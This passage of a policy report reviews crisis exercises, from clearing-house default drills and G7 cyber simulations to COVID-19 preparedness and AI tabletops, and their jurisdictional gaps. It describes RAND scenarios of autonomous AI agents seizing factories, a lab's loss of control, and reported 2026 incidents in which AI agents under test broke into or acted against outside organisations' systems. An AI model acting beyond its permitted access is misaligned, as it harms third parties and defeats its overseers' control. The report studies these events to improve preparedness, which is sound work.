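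Part of the recommendation asked the three EU financial supervisory authorities to map the legal and practical barriers to such a framework. They delivered their analysis by July 2025, and the ESRB's *Summary Compliance report* (2026) rates them "largely compliant". This rating covers only the analysis, so the barriers may remain. The ESRB's recommendations are not binding, and the supervisory authorities have made further work on the framework conditional on available resources.

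### When 38 clearing houses rehearse at once

The most informative findings from a worldwide financial exercise concern clearing houses, which stand between the buyer and the seller in a trade so that each still gets what it is owed if the other fails. When a member defaults, the clearing house has to auction that member's positions to the remaining members. Large banks belong to many clearing houses, so one bank's failure could set off auctions in several countries on the same day.

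In November 2025, 38 clearing houses rehearsed a default at the same time, up from 32 in 2023. The industry body CCP Global coordinated the exercise. Five authorities from Germany, the UK, the United States and the EU advised on the design, monitored the results and then surveyed 73 clearing members and clients. The Bank of England's *2025 CCP Global International Default Simulation* (2026) gives their joint conclusions.

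The clearing houses and their members generally managed the default successfully, but overlapping demands strained some firms. Several clearing houses needed the same experienced traders, and some members gave up optional work to meet their obligations elsewhere. Clearing houses also used different file formats and bidding conventions. For example, they did not all use plus and minus signs the same way, so a hurried trader could misread what was on offer.

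The 2023 exercise had already identified these differences. The five authorities again called for progress and suggested a voluntary standard that clearing houses could offer alongside their own formats. None of the five supervises all 38 clearing houses, and a voluntary standard is the obvious choice when nobody can impose a common one. This lack of authority also explains why an inconsistency that seems harmless can persist from one exercise to the next, even though every participant would benefit from removing it.

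Anti-money-laundering checks caused another problem. When a member defaults, its clients can sometimes move their positions to another member, but the new member must complete these checks first. Participants found this hard to do in the short time available, particularly for clients that had not arranged a backup. An emergency measure that financial stability authorities favour can therefore fail because of a rule from another area of law. Planners of AI exercises should expect similar problems from procurement, employment or medical confidentiality law, and invite someone who knows those rules.

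The exercise was less demanding than a real default would be. Most clearing houses used live market prices, although a large member's failure would almost certainly disrupt the markets. Some included only a few of the products such a member would hold. The five authorities reported these weaknesses along with the results and are considering a common market scenario for the next exercise, expected in 2027.

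### The G7's exercises and their missing findings

The G7 has held at least three cross-border cyber exercises for financial authorities. The first was planned for June 2019 and lasted three days. A Bank of France official quoted by Insurance Journal (2019) said it would simulate a malware attack and involve 24 central banks, market authorities and finance ministries. Companies from France, Italy, Germany and Japan would also take part, according to Business Insurance's *G7 countries to simulate cross border cyberattack* (2019).

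The G7 Cyber Expert Group, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the financial sector, held another exercise on 17 April 2024. The ECB's *G7 Cyber Expert Group conducts cross-border coordination exercise in the financial sector* (2024) reports that 23 authorities and some private companies responded to a large simulated attack on financial institutions and market infrastructures in all seven countries. The main aim was to improve how authorities communicate and coordinate their responses.

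The most recent G7 exercise took place on 18 May 2026 and again simulated an attack on all seven countries. The Bank of Canada's *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026) announced it on 31 July, more than ten weeks later. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026) says that the exercise tested "key improvements" identified through earlier simulations and workshops, and that the group has adopted a long-term strategy to hold exercises more often and more consistently.

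This suggests that the G7 is learning from one exercise to the next. But neither the 2024 nor the 2026 announcement identifies a problem the participants found, so outsiders can't tell what the improvements were or whether they worked. They also can't tell whether two authorities ever claimed authority over the same decision, or how long it took one country to warn another.

Leaders' exercises on failing global banks are similarly private. The EU's Single Resolution Board (SRB, 2026) announced that the heads of the American, British and Banking Union authorities met for one in Washington on 18 April 2026. The series began in 2014, and the SRB (2022) counted six events before the 2022 meeting. The announcements describe only the purpose of the meetings, though officials who have met before are more likely to trust one another in a crisis.

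Authorities have good reasons to keep some details secret. A detailed account of a cyber exercise could show attackers where defences are weak, and news that regulators doubt they could handle a bank's failure might frighten its depositors. Officials may also be more candid when they know their mistakes will stay private.

Other exercises have published some of their findings. Denmark published the shared findings and gave seven of the participants their own confidential reports. After the 2024 cyber stress test, the Bank of England released the general findings and then relaxed confidentiality so that firms could discuss their experience. The G7 could likewise publish its findings on disputes over authority, which are usually less useful to an attacker than technical weaknesses. *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the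 G7's finance ministers have agreed to hold tabletop exercises on AI, so the group will soon have another opportunity. Even a one-page list of the decisions that two authorities claimed, and those that none did, would give other regulators more information than the announcements so far.

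## What have AI exercises tested so far?

The G7's finance ministers can draw on several earlier AI exercises, mostly tabletops lasting a few hours. CISA held two in 2024, and research institutes have since put officials through fictional crises ranging from criminal misuse of a model to a worldwide attack by AI agents. These exercises have revealed a good deal about what governments would need in an AI crisis but much less about which authority could lawfully do what, mainly because several organisers asked everyone to play members of the same government.

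### CISA's exercises and their playbook

CISA held its first AI exercise in June 2024, when more than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours discussing a cyber incident involving an AI system. It held a second later that year. Both took place within the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with companies and other governments.

Three of the four objectives in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* mention information sharing. CISA also wanted to see how companies respond to an AI incident that unfolds in several stages, and where government and industry response plans fall short. In the second exercise, AI companies and infrastructure operators adopting AI tested a draft playbook for working together on AI security incidents. CISA has put the scenarios online, so other organisations can reuse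 them.

CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025. It is voluntary and doesn't change companies' legal duties. A bank that tells CISA about a compromised chatbot still has to work out when to tell its regulators.

Lucas, a participant, praised CISA's exercise and supported the partnership in *Thoughts*, but doubted that CISA had chosen the right problem and argued that "information sharing" was too broad to be useful. Lucas wanted organisers to begin by asking what information each organisation lacks and why others withhold it. A company may already know whom to call but stay silent because it sees more risk than benefit in calling, in which case another channel would not help. Its customers, suppliers and competitors may also be in the same group. Government agencies differ just as much, and Lucas cited the Justice and Defense Departments, which have very different missions, powers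 and data. A company might readily send technical details to the military but hesitate to give the same file to prosecutors.

Lucas also questioned whether AI incidents need separate arrangements, arguing that AI is a technique that finance, health care and cybersecurity each adopt, and that each field's existing procedures are robust enough to adapt. That seems right when an incident stays within one field. If a bank's chatbot leaks account details, the bank already has a supervisor, a reporting deadline and a crisis plan. The argument is weaker when one supplier's fault affects a bank and a hospital on the same day, because both fields' procedures could work as intended without anyone comparing the two cases. Planners could test this by simulating a shared-supplier incident using only existing procedures and listing the decisions that nobody made.

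These are one person's impressions, but they are valuable because the playbook CISA made from its lessons describes what organisations should do and does not record where the players disagreed.

### Three cabinets and a misused model

The most relevant recent exercises took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe, a policy research organisation, ran them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), published on 1 July, reports the findings. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a national cabinet, with 45 to 60 officials taking part in all.

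The exercises followed RAND's "Day After" method, in which players discuss a crisis and then receive an update that changes the problem. In the first turn, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. In the second turn, a rival model appeared with the same abilities and few safety constraints. It was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it on their own computers.

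In the first turn, ministers dealing with FlowGPT could put pressure on its developer. The second turn was a good test of that approach because criminals could now download an equivalent model, so restricting FlowGPT would no longer stop them. The ministers had to find measures that did not depend on one company's cooperation.

Participants had no agreed trigger for treating AI-enabled attacks as a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They asked for governments to set escalation thresholds in advance. This supports Gomez and colleagues' case for testing such thresholds in exercises, but an exercise with a single cabinet can only show that its own government lacks one. Finding out whether thresholds differ would require more than one authority to take part. For instance, a financial supervisor might count affected clients while an interior ministry counts attacks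 on public services, so one declares an emergency two days before the other.

The officials also had no independent way to assess FlowGPT's risks. They relied on what its developer chose to tell them, and the developer had an interest in playing the risks down. Their own government's support for the company added to the difficulty, because acting against it meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a strategic asset. Shamir and colleagues report that public funding and procurement could give governments leverage to obtain more information. This might work for a company like FlowGPT's developer, but it would do little to persuade one that neither receives nor wants public money.

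The format left out another route under EU law, through the AI Office, though the Commission could not yet fine developers when these sessions took place. Every player sat in a national cabinet, so nobody could say what the AI Office would do, or object if ministers tried to do its job. If the organisers repeat the exercise, they could add a player for the AI Office and find out whether the officials depend on the developer because they lack legal power, lack technical staff or don't know whom to ask.

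Participants thought that international cooperation was necessary but that negotiations were too slow for the crisis. They also debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks only within small groups of trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. The finding about speed is plausible but weakly supported, because only one country's cabinet took part. It probably reflects how long officials expected other governments to take. A functional exercise could have timed a real reply.

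In the exercise, national agencies had no baseline review of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first. Participants found specific, practical advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad public warning or silence. A cabinet can agree on that policy quickly, but the exercise included no hospitals, which might have pointed out that their health regulator and the national cybersecurity agency could give them different advice.

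### An attack that nobody could attribute

RAND has run a separate series of exercises in the United States. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, October 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, held over two months from spring 2025. Players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor and chaired the meeting. Each run took two hours and required no preparation, which made it easier to recruit busy people.

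The scenario began with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. In Los Angeles, 26 people had died, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, players learned that AI agents were acting on their own, spreading through computer systems around the world and taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

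The players' preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the attacker was a rogue AI agent, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation, so a wrong guess would have had serious consequences. The players therefore also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

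Uncertainty about the cause would divide regulators too. If driverless cars crashed because hackers had taken control of them, CISA and the FBI would expect to play the main roles. If a software update caused the crashes, the road safety regulator would expect to lead and could order a recall. On the first day, both groups could have good reason to think the case was theirs. The RAND players had to decide which country or group to blame, but they never had to decide which American authority should take charge while the cause was unclear.

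In all four runs, players wanted to shut down only the infected systems but doubted that the government could do this. They did not know which systems were in use, which were most vulnerable or how officials would get the many companies involved to switch them off. Lacking a better guide, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines, and in two runs players raised the risks to security and civil rights.

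This may be a jurisdictional gap, but the format makes it hard to tell whether no regulator has the necessary power or the regulator that has it was absent. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for driverless cars, the Federal Aviation Administration regulates drones, and state and federal environmental regulators oversee water utilities. Some of these bodies can already suspend an operator. RAND invited serving officials from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence community, none of which does those jobs. Someone from the motor vehicles department could have quickly told the players what it can order and how long that takes.

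RAND counted 50 participants across the four runs, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations. Eleven of the officials were in the fourth run, which had no analysts. Findings from all four runs, such as the doubts about a selective shutdown, are more convincing than those from one or two, because a group made up entirely of officials reached the same view. RAND analysts chose the key issues from notes and observation. They were looking for the judgements, capabilities and plans that players needed, not for disputes about legal authority.

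*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger RAND project of ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials and subject experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They also weighed whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people most likely to misuse them, and how far security should limit science and commerce.

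An AI-made virus would worsen the confusion over leadership seen in Crimson Contagion by adding another source of evidence. The CDC might see an unusual cluster of illness while an AI developer finds suspicious requests in its records. A better early warning system would be of limited use if neither knew about the other's evidence, or if the developer's lawyers would release the records only to the police.

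### Giving the players different interests

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran an exercise on 8 April 2025 at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a scenario that opened with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. Signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure followed, then the possibility that China had developed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Participants played separate bodies, including the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government.

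Separate roles gave players a reason to disagree. The institute reports that they had to deal with "divergent priorities, institutional blind spots" and the limits of making decisions under pressure. One attendee, Peter Huang, complained that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. CISA had published its playbook three months earlier, but it covers cybersecurity incidents, so Huang could still have been right about a model that escapes its developer's control.

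The institute's short account does not describe a specific dispute or how the players settled it. The roles it names also come from diplomacy and intelligence. Agencies in those fields argue over what a report means and how to respond, but they seldom give orders to a hospital or a bank. The symposium drew people from government, industry, universities and think tanks, so a participant playing the CIA may not have known what the agency can lawfully share, and may have invented a legal obstacle or overlooked a real one. Still, the exercise is evidence that organisers can introduce competing interests into a short session at little expense.

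### What AI companies rehearse

AI companies hold their own exercises, mostly in private. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported on 9 October that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were working through what would happen politically after a catastrophic AI event. They considered a cyberattack the most likely cause, and expected it to cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

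OpenAI confirmed that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and said that it did not treat these scenarios as inevitable. Its description fits the usual meaning of a tabletop exercise. Anthropic declined to comment. According to Curi, the planning includes worst cases but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, so that the companies can influence the laws politicians turn to after a disaster.

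This is a rehearsal for the political consequences of an incident, and it could leave a company unprepared for the first few hours. A developer could learn more by giving its lawyers and engineers the chatbot leak scenario and asking them to list every authority they must notify, in what order and by when. It could do this without outside help, but it could not find out alone whether two regulators would give it incompatible orders. A company that practises only with its own staff will also tend to assume that regulators will behave as its lawyers predict. Curi's account does not mention a regulator taking part in any of these rehearsals.

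### What financial authorities are planning

Financial authorities took up the subject out of concern about cybersecurity. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors on 28 August 2026. Its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, warned that the most advanced AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks, and that the danger was greater because many firms depend on a few suppliers. *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the letter urged the sector to prepare for disruption at several firms or at a supplier they share, and to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning empty machines.

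The FSB (2026) also called on authorities to support the safe release and use of AI models. Financial supervisors have little say over when a developer releases a model, so the request goes beyond their usual remit. The FSB did not say who should act if a finance ministry wants to delay a release and the authority responsible for AI does not. A scenario built around a shared supplier, as the letter implies, would be a good way to explore that question.

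The G7 moved towards an exercise in stages. In May its finance ministers and central bank governors agreed to exchange more information about frontier models, according to the Japanese Financial Services Agency's *Summary of the Joint Press Conference by Minister Katayama* (2026). In June the G7's leaders tasked them with examining AI's risks and opportunities in finance, according to MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026). The ministers and governors met again in Bangkok on 15 October, and Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced the tabletop exercises the next day.

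Japanese officials told Reuters that the G7's finance ministers had approved exercises that will simulate AI-driven cyberattacks and test how financial authorities respond (Colliander, 2026, *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*). The ministers' deputies had discussed the idea beforehand. According to the officials, the authorities will use the results to check their procedures and revise their crisis manuals, and private financial firms may join, depending on the scenario.

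The official statement from France, which held the G7 presidency, was more cautious. It said only that the ministers and governors had discussed how frontier models affect cyber risk in finance and how to strengthen "collective preparedness". Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7* concluded that the statement confirmed only part of an earlier Financial Times report, which had described possible tabletops to assess the danger of frontier AI agents. The evidence that exercises are planned therefore comes mainly from what Japanese officials told reporters. Officials had not set a date by 17 October, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

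The two descriptions imply different exercises. If criminals use AI to attack banks, the G7 can adapt its existing cyber exercises by making the attack faster. But if a bank's own AI agent starts moving customers' money in ways nobody intended, there may be no attacker to pursue. The bank would need the agent's developer to explain the fault, and the authorities that supervise AI and protect personal data would also have an interest in the explanation.

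The choice of participants will matter as much as the scenario. Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities took part in the G7's May 2026 cyber exercise (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2026). An AI exercise with the same participants could show that two countries' supervisors each expect to lead. But because no data protection authority would be present, it could not reveal a conflict between a supervisor that wants a bank to keep a system running and a data protection authority that wants it switched off.

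Bringing in private firms would help, but some may not be ready. Colliander notes that in May, Sweden's financial supervisor found weaknesses in continuity, crisis and recovery plans among the 50 financial firms and trading platforms it surveyed. Sweden is not in the G7, but if firms in G7 countries have similar problems, participants could spend most of an exercise on the firms' plans and never reach the disagreements between authorities.

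### Which problems could the players have noticed?

The table below compares what each exercise could have revealed about the five kinds of jurisdictional problem, based on who took part and what they had to do. "If raised" means that players could have mentioned the problem but nothing in the known design required them to address it. The AI companies' rehearsals are left out because too little about them is public.

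| Exercise | No authority has the power | Several claim the lead | Conflicting orders | Mismatched deadlines or thresholds | Information cannot pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, two exercises, 2024 | If raised | If raised | No | If raised | Yes, between companies and government |
| RAND Europe and partners, published 2026 | Partly: power over the developer | Between ministers only | No | Partly: the lack of a national threshold | Partly: from the developer, and between allies |
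| RAND, rogue agents, 2025 | Partly: power to shut systems down | Between departments only | No | No | Partly: from companies to government |
| RAND, AI-made virus, published 2026 | If raised | Between departments only | No | No | If raised |
| Institute for Security and Technology, 2025 | If raised | Between security agencies | No | No | Yes, between security agencies |
| G7 AI exercises, planned | Within finance | Within finance | If firms join | If firms join | Within finance |

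No completed exercise in the table was well suited to revealing conflicting orders. To reveal them, an exercise needs at least two players with the power to instruct the same company, and someone to play the company and try to obey. CISA included companies, but it wanted to improve voluntary cooperation. RAND's players had enormous power in the scenario, but they used it together.

A cabinet exercise can still expose some jurisdictional problems. The European officials noticed that they had no threshold and no independent source of information, and the American players noticed that they did not know how to shut down infected machines. RAND also asked its American players to represent the interests of their assigned offices, so the secretaries of State and War could have argued over who should lead. Smith and colleagues record disagreements, including one over whether civilians should destroy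 dangerous robots themselves, but none over which department was in charge. The National Security Advisor was chairing and everyone was advising the same president, so the players had little reason to argue about it.

In many important cases, regulators have no common superior. EU law requires data protection authorities to act independently, so a minister cannot tell one to drop an order that the finance ministry objects to. When players in a cabinet exercise agree that "the regulator will suspend the model", they may have agreed on something that none of them could order. The regulator might refuse, take a month to gather evidence or suspend a different part of the system, and a second regulator might tell the company to keep the system running.

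## Did exercises foresee the crises that followed, and were their findings acted on?

In a real crisis, nobody can pause the clock, waive a procedure or assume that an absent regulator agrees, so comparing exercises with the crises that followed is a good check on what players promised one another. The comparison can mislead, because after any disaster somebody can find an old report that seems to have predicted it. A fair comparison has to distinguish between what officials foresaw, what they missed, and what they knew about but did not fix.

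### COVID-19 in the United States

The first American case of COVID-19 was confirmed on 21 January 2020, five months after Crimson Contagion ended. HHS had learned from the exercise that people would be unsure whether HHS or FEMA was in charge, but it had not rehearsed what would happen if the lead passed from one to the other during the response.

FEMA's *Pandemic Response to Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2021) describes how leadership of the federal response passed from HHS to FEMA in March 2020. On 13 March, President Trump declared a nationwide emergency and announced that HHS would continue to lead. The adapted pandemic plan that the two agencies finished that month also gave HHS the lead. On 18 March, the president and vice president told FEMA's administrator that FEMA would lead instead. State governors learned of the change in a video conference the next day, and on 20 March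 the agencies set up a joint group of senior officials to make the main decisions.

Senior officials told FEMA's evaluators that the lines of authority stayed clear, but managers and task force members found them unclear. Some still relied on the announcement of 13 March because they did not know about the conversation on 18 March or the call with the governors. Others did not know which decisions they could make themselves and which they had to send to the joint group. The confusion among staff is well documented, since FEMA drew on 244 interviews, 44 group debriefs and more than 7,000 survey responses. But FEMA assessed only its own work, and HHS might describe those days differently.

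Legal uncertainty added to the confusion. Crimson Contagion's players had worried that a pandemic might not qualify for disaster money under the Stafford Act. The declaration of 13 March largely settled that question but raised another, because the 2016 directive that let HHS lead did not specify what happens to the lead department's role once the president makes a Stafford Act declaration. No president had declared a nationwide emergency under that part of the Act before, and FEMA had never led the response to a national pandemic.

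Play in Crimson Contagion began 47 days after the first American case in its scenario, and in the real pandemic the lead moved to FEMA on day 57. HHS officials later explained that exercises had assumed FEMA would not lead, based on their reading of the Stafford Act. That reading was sensible, but it meant that hundreds of officials practised an arrangement that the White House then dropped. One inject, a call from the White House moving the lead to FEMA, would have tested how quickly the news reached the people doing the work.

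HHS also missed the smaller problem of bringing citizens home from abroad during a pandemic. It had never rehearsed this, even though Crimson Contagion's scenario began with tourists in China. When the first evacuation flight from Wuhan reached its quarantine site, HHS's agencies were unsure which of them was in charge.

HHS and FEMA said they had no time to act on Crimson Contagion's findings before the real pandemic arrived. Five months is too short to change a law and barely long enough to rewrite a national plan, but the findings were not new, which weakens the agencies' excuse.

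### What 74 exercises found

Many of the exercises' findings were not acted on, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) counted 74 exercises on biological threats between 2009 and 2019, at least three every year, in which two or more federal departments or agencies took part. Of the 71 exercises whose threat GAO could identify, 24 concerned deliberate attacks, 22 natural influenza, 13 other natural diseases in people and 12 diseases of animals or plants.

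GAO could obtain an after-action report or other detailed records for only 42 of the 74. Agencies said that some of the missing reports had never been written or could not be found. In other cases, the agency did not have the right to release the report and could not work out who did. The planners of the next exercise could not use any lessons in those documents.

GAO then analysed 19 after-action reports in detail, 11 from exercises and eight from the real responses to H1N1 influenza, Ebola and Zika. They contained 507 findings, of which 225 concerned the work of two or more federal agencies. Seventy of these described strengths, and 155 described weaknesses:

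| Area | Weaknesses involving several agencies |
|---|---|
| Coordinating operations and resources | 54 |
| Managing information | 52 |
| Developing, exercising and updating plans | 22 |
| Other, such as public messaging | 27 |

"Coordinating operations" covers the distribution of supplies as well as unclear roles, so not all 54 weaknesses were disputes about authority. GAO picked the reports by judgement and favoured exercises with many federal participants, where problems between agencies are more likely to appear. It did not check whether agencies had fixed each problem. The sample still shows that the same kinds of weakness kept appearing over the whole period, and that officials met them again during COVID-19.

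Agencies also practised coordination more than any other ability. Of the 28 exercises whose reports listed the abilities under test, 27 included it. Reports may have kept finding coordination problems because practice was not fixing them, or because evaluators mostly find weaknesses where they look for them. The record on supplies supports the second explanation. None of the 28 exercises set out to test supply chain security, and only four single exercises and one series covered logistics. When masks and testing kits ran short in 2020, officials had many earlier reports about unclear roles but far fewer about how to distribute scarce goods nationally.

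GAO's main criticism was that the four departments responsible for biodefence did not routinely compare exercise results to find patterns and root causes. FEMA reviewed the exercise reports that reached its national exercise programme, but many exercises took place outside that programme. No organisation could make one department carry out a correction that another needed. Two public health associations worried that lessons disappear when a new administration takes office.

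Homeland security officials disagreed with the more pessimistic view, arguing that each exercise tends to address gaps exposed by the last and that preparedness had improved steadily since 2009. For example, planners revised the main plan for biological incidents in 2017 using lessons from anthrax exercises and real outbreaks, and FEMA and HHS staff worked together in one operations centre in 2020. Both accounts could be true if agencies fix the problems within their own control but leave those that no single agency controls.

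GAO made 16 recommendations, four to each department. It asked them to define the abilities needed for a major biological incident, set shared priorities for exercises, report results in a consistent way, and track causes together. Three departments agreed and the Department of Defense partly agreed. Some asked GAO to route the work through the Biodefense Steering Committee, a group of cabinet secretaries, and GAO did so.

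GAO has since closed all 16 recommendations as "no longer valid", although the departments had not completed them. The steering committee and its working group ceased to exist under a new national strategy in 2022, and nobody took over their duties. The White House now leads the work and may be tracking exercise results in some other way, but closing the recommendations did not fix the problems they addressed. GAO (2023) also found that 21 of 29 recommendations on preparing for biological incidents were still unimplemented in March 2023. Chris Currie, the GAO director responsible for the 2021 review, told Federal News Network that officials had spent much time and money on reviews after past disasters, but "often the gaps are not closed".

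### COVID-19 in the United Kingdom

The final report on Exercise Cygnus, an influenza exercise held in 2016, warned British officials that the country's preparedness and response were "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that the lessons had been kept secret from local government, as Peters reported in *Lloyd: Pandemic simulation kept secret from sector*. Councils run social care and local public health, so they would have had to make many of the improvements.

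The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) devotes a chapter to learning from experience and follows a discussion of the value of pandemic exercises with a section headed "A lack of action". A summary of the report by NHS Providers (2024), which represents NHS trusts, lists a failure to learn fully from past exercises and outbreaks, too little attention to systems for testing, tracing and isolating people, and outdated policy documents full of jargon. The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans* reports that officials put preparations for leaving the EU without a deal ahead of Cygnus's recommendations, which explains some of the inaction. Ministers may have had good reasons, since shortages of medicine and food were a nearer danger in 2018 and 2019, but the choice delayed work on weaknesses that an exercise had already identified.

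Planning for the wrong disease was a separate problem. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*, critics blamed the government for basing its early response on an influenza plan, and the former chief medical officer Sally Davies expressed regret about this. Officials had also rehearsed for a coronavirus in Exercise Alice, a February 2016 tabletop about MERS, which had spread in the Middle East and South Korea. The exercise raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing, but it did not substantially change the main plan.

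The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's recommendations are mostly about follow-up. Each government should publish its findings within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six, and all exercise reports and emergency plans should go into one online archive for the whole UK. The inquiry also recommended a single independent statutory body responsible for preparedness and response across the whole system. Such a body could ask a health minister why a problem had not been fixed on time. In its response, the UK government promised to monitor for itself whether it was carrying out its commitments.

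DHSC missed the three-month deadline for Exercise Pegasus, the first test of the new timetable. Its pandemic strategy included some early findings, but they would have given councils little detail for fixing their own plans.

### Northern Rock and Credit Suisse

In one banking case, officials knew of a weakness and did not fix it, and in another they had a fix ready but chose not to use it.

In 2007 the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, then the banking supervisor, shared responsibility for British banks in trouble. They had rehearsed a banking crisis together before Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, lost access to funding that summer. They published little about those simulations, so outsiders cannot tell how closely any of them resembled the real case. But Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded in 2009 that the Treasury had known since 2004 that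 it needed better ways to deal with a failing bank, and had not made this work a priority.

When the news broke, Britain still had no special legal procedure for failing banks, and deposit insurance covered only the first £2,000 in full. Customers queued to withdraw their savings on 14 September, and three days later the government guaranteed their deposits. The House of Commons Treasury Committee later criticised the three authorities for lacking clear leadership. Parliament created a permanent procedure in the Banking Act 2009. Another simulation in 2006 would probably have added little, because the Treasury already knew what was missing and only Parliament could supply it.

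The Swiss authorities had spent years preparing a resolution plan for Credit Suisse with their American and British counterparts. On 19 March 2023 they instead announced that its rival UBS would take it over, with government support. They had feared that using the plan in nervous markets could cause a wider crisis. The Financial Stability Board reviewed the case that October and concluded that the plan had been a workable alternative.

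Officials had therefore prepared to carry out a resolution of Credit Suisse, but in the end they had to choose between resolution and a takeover. An exercise that starts after the authority has decided to resolve the bank leaves out the decision that ministers will find hardest. In 2022 the Swiss government had proposed a law allowing the state to guarantee emergency loans to a failing bank, but it was not in force when Credit Suisse needed it, so ministers had to introduce the measure by emergency decree.

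A regulator that can suspend a hospital's AI software could face a similar choice, because patients may depend on the software and ministers may press for a gentler option.

### The AI incidents of 2026

The AI exercises held so far are too recent to judge how well their findings were acted on, but their scenarios can be compared with real events in 2026. RAND's exercise involved AI agents acting on their own, and the Institute for Security and Technology's involved a possible loss of control at a laboratory. Real agents did act beyond their developers' control in 2026, though on a far smaller scale. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists incidents involving OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* (Dempsey) cites one count that puts the total in the tens of thousands.

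Several of the best-documented cases began during tests of what AI models could do. While developers and outside evaluators were running these tests, the models acted against the systems of organisations that had not agreed to take part. No published exercise is known to have used a test as its setting. The table shows who learned of each case and under what duty.

| Incident | Who learned of it, and from whom | When | Duty to report |
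|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | The public and the EU's AI Office, from OpenAI | After the break-in in July | Open to argument in the EU, because the main model was unreleased; none in California |
| Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reach outside systems in tests involving the evaluation firm Irregular | The public, from the developers | By 7 August | Unresolved |
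| An Anthropic model acts against outside software developers in a UK AI Security Institute evaluation | The public, from the institute | Early August | None reported |
| OpenAI's agents post on a German wiki | The public, after outside researchers found the agents; the Commission, from OpenAI | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September; the date of its report is not public | Unclear where there is no measurable harm |
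| "RubyGems" incident at OpenAI | The AI Office knew, but had no formal report from OpenAI | September | Depends on severity, which the law leaves unclear |
| Other activity found in OpenAI's own review | Dozens of affected organisations, from OpenAI | In stages, still continuing in late September | None reported |
| Agents in a Trajectory Labs evaluation target Epoch AI's website | The public, from Epoch AI, the organisation affected | After three events in October | None reported |

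The public often learned of these cases because a company or a victim chose to speak. California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Arnold and Llerena had already concluded much the same from the law's wording. OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A European Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI about the RubyGems incident but had not received a formal report (Euractiv, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

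Companies had few duties to report, but within weeks they faced investigations by more than one regulator. California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. The news came a day after reports of a probable inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). By mid-October the AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews, while lawyers disputed whether the AI Act applied to these cases at all (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A company in that position needs to know whether what it tells one investigator will reach the others, but no AI exercise has yet included that question.

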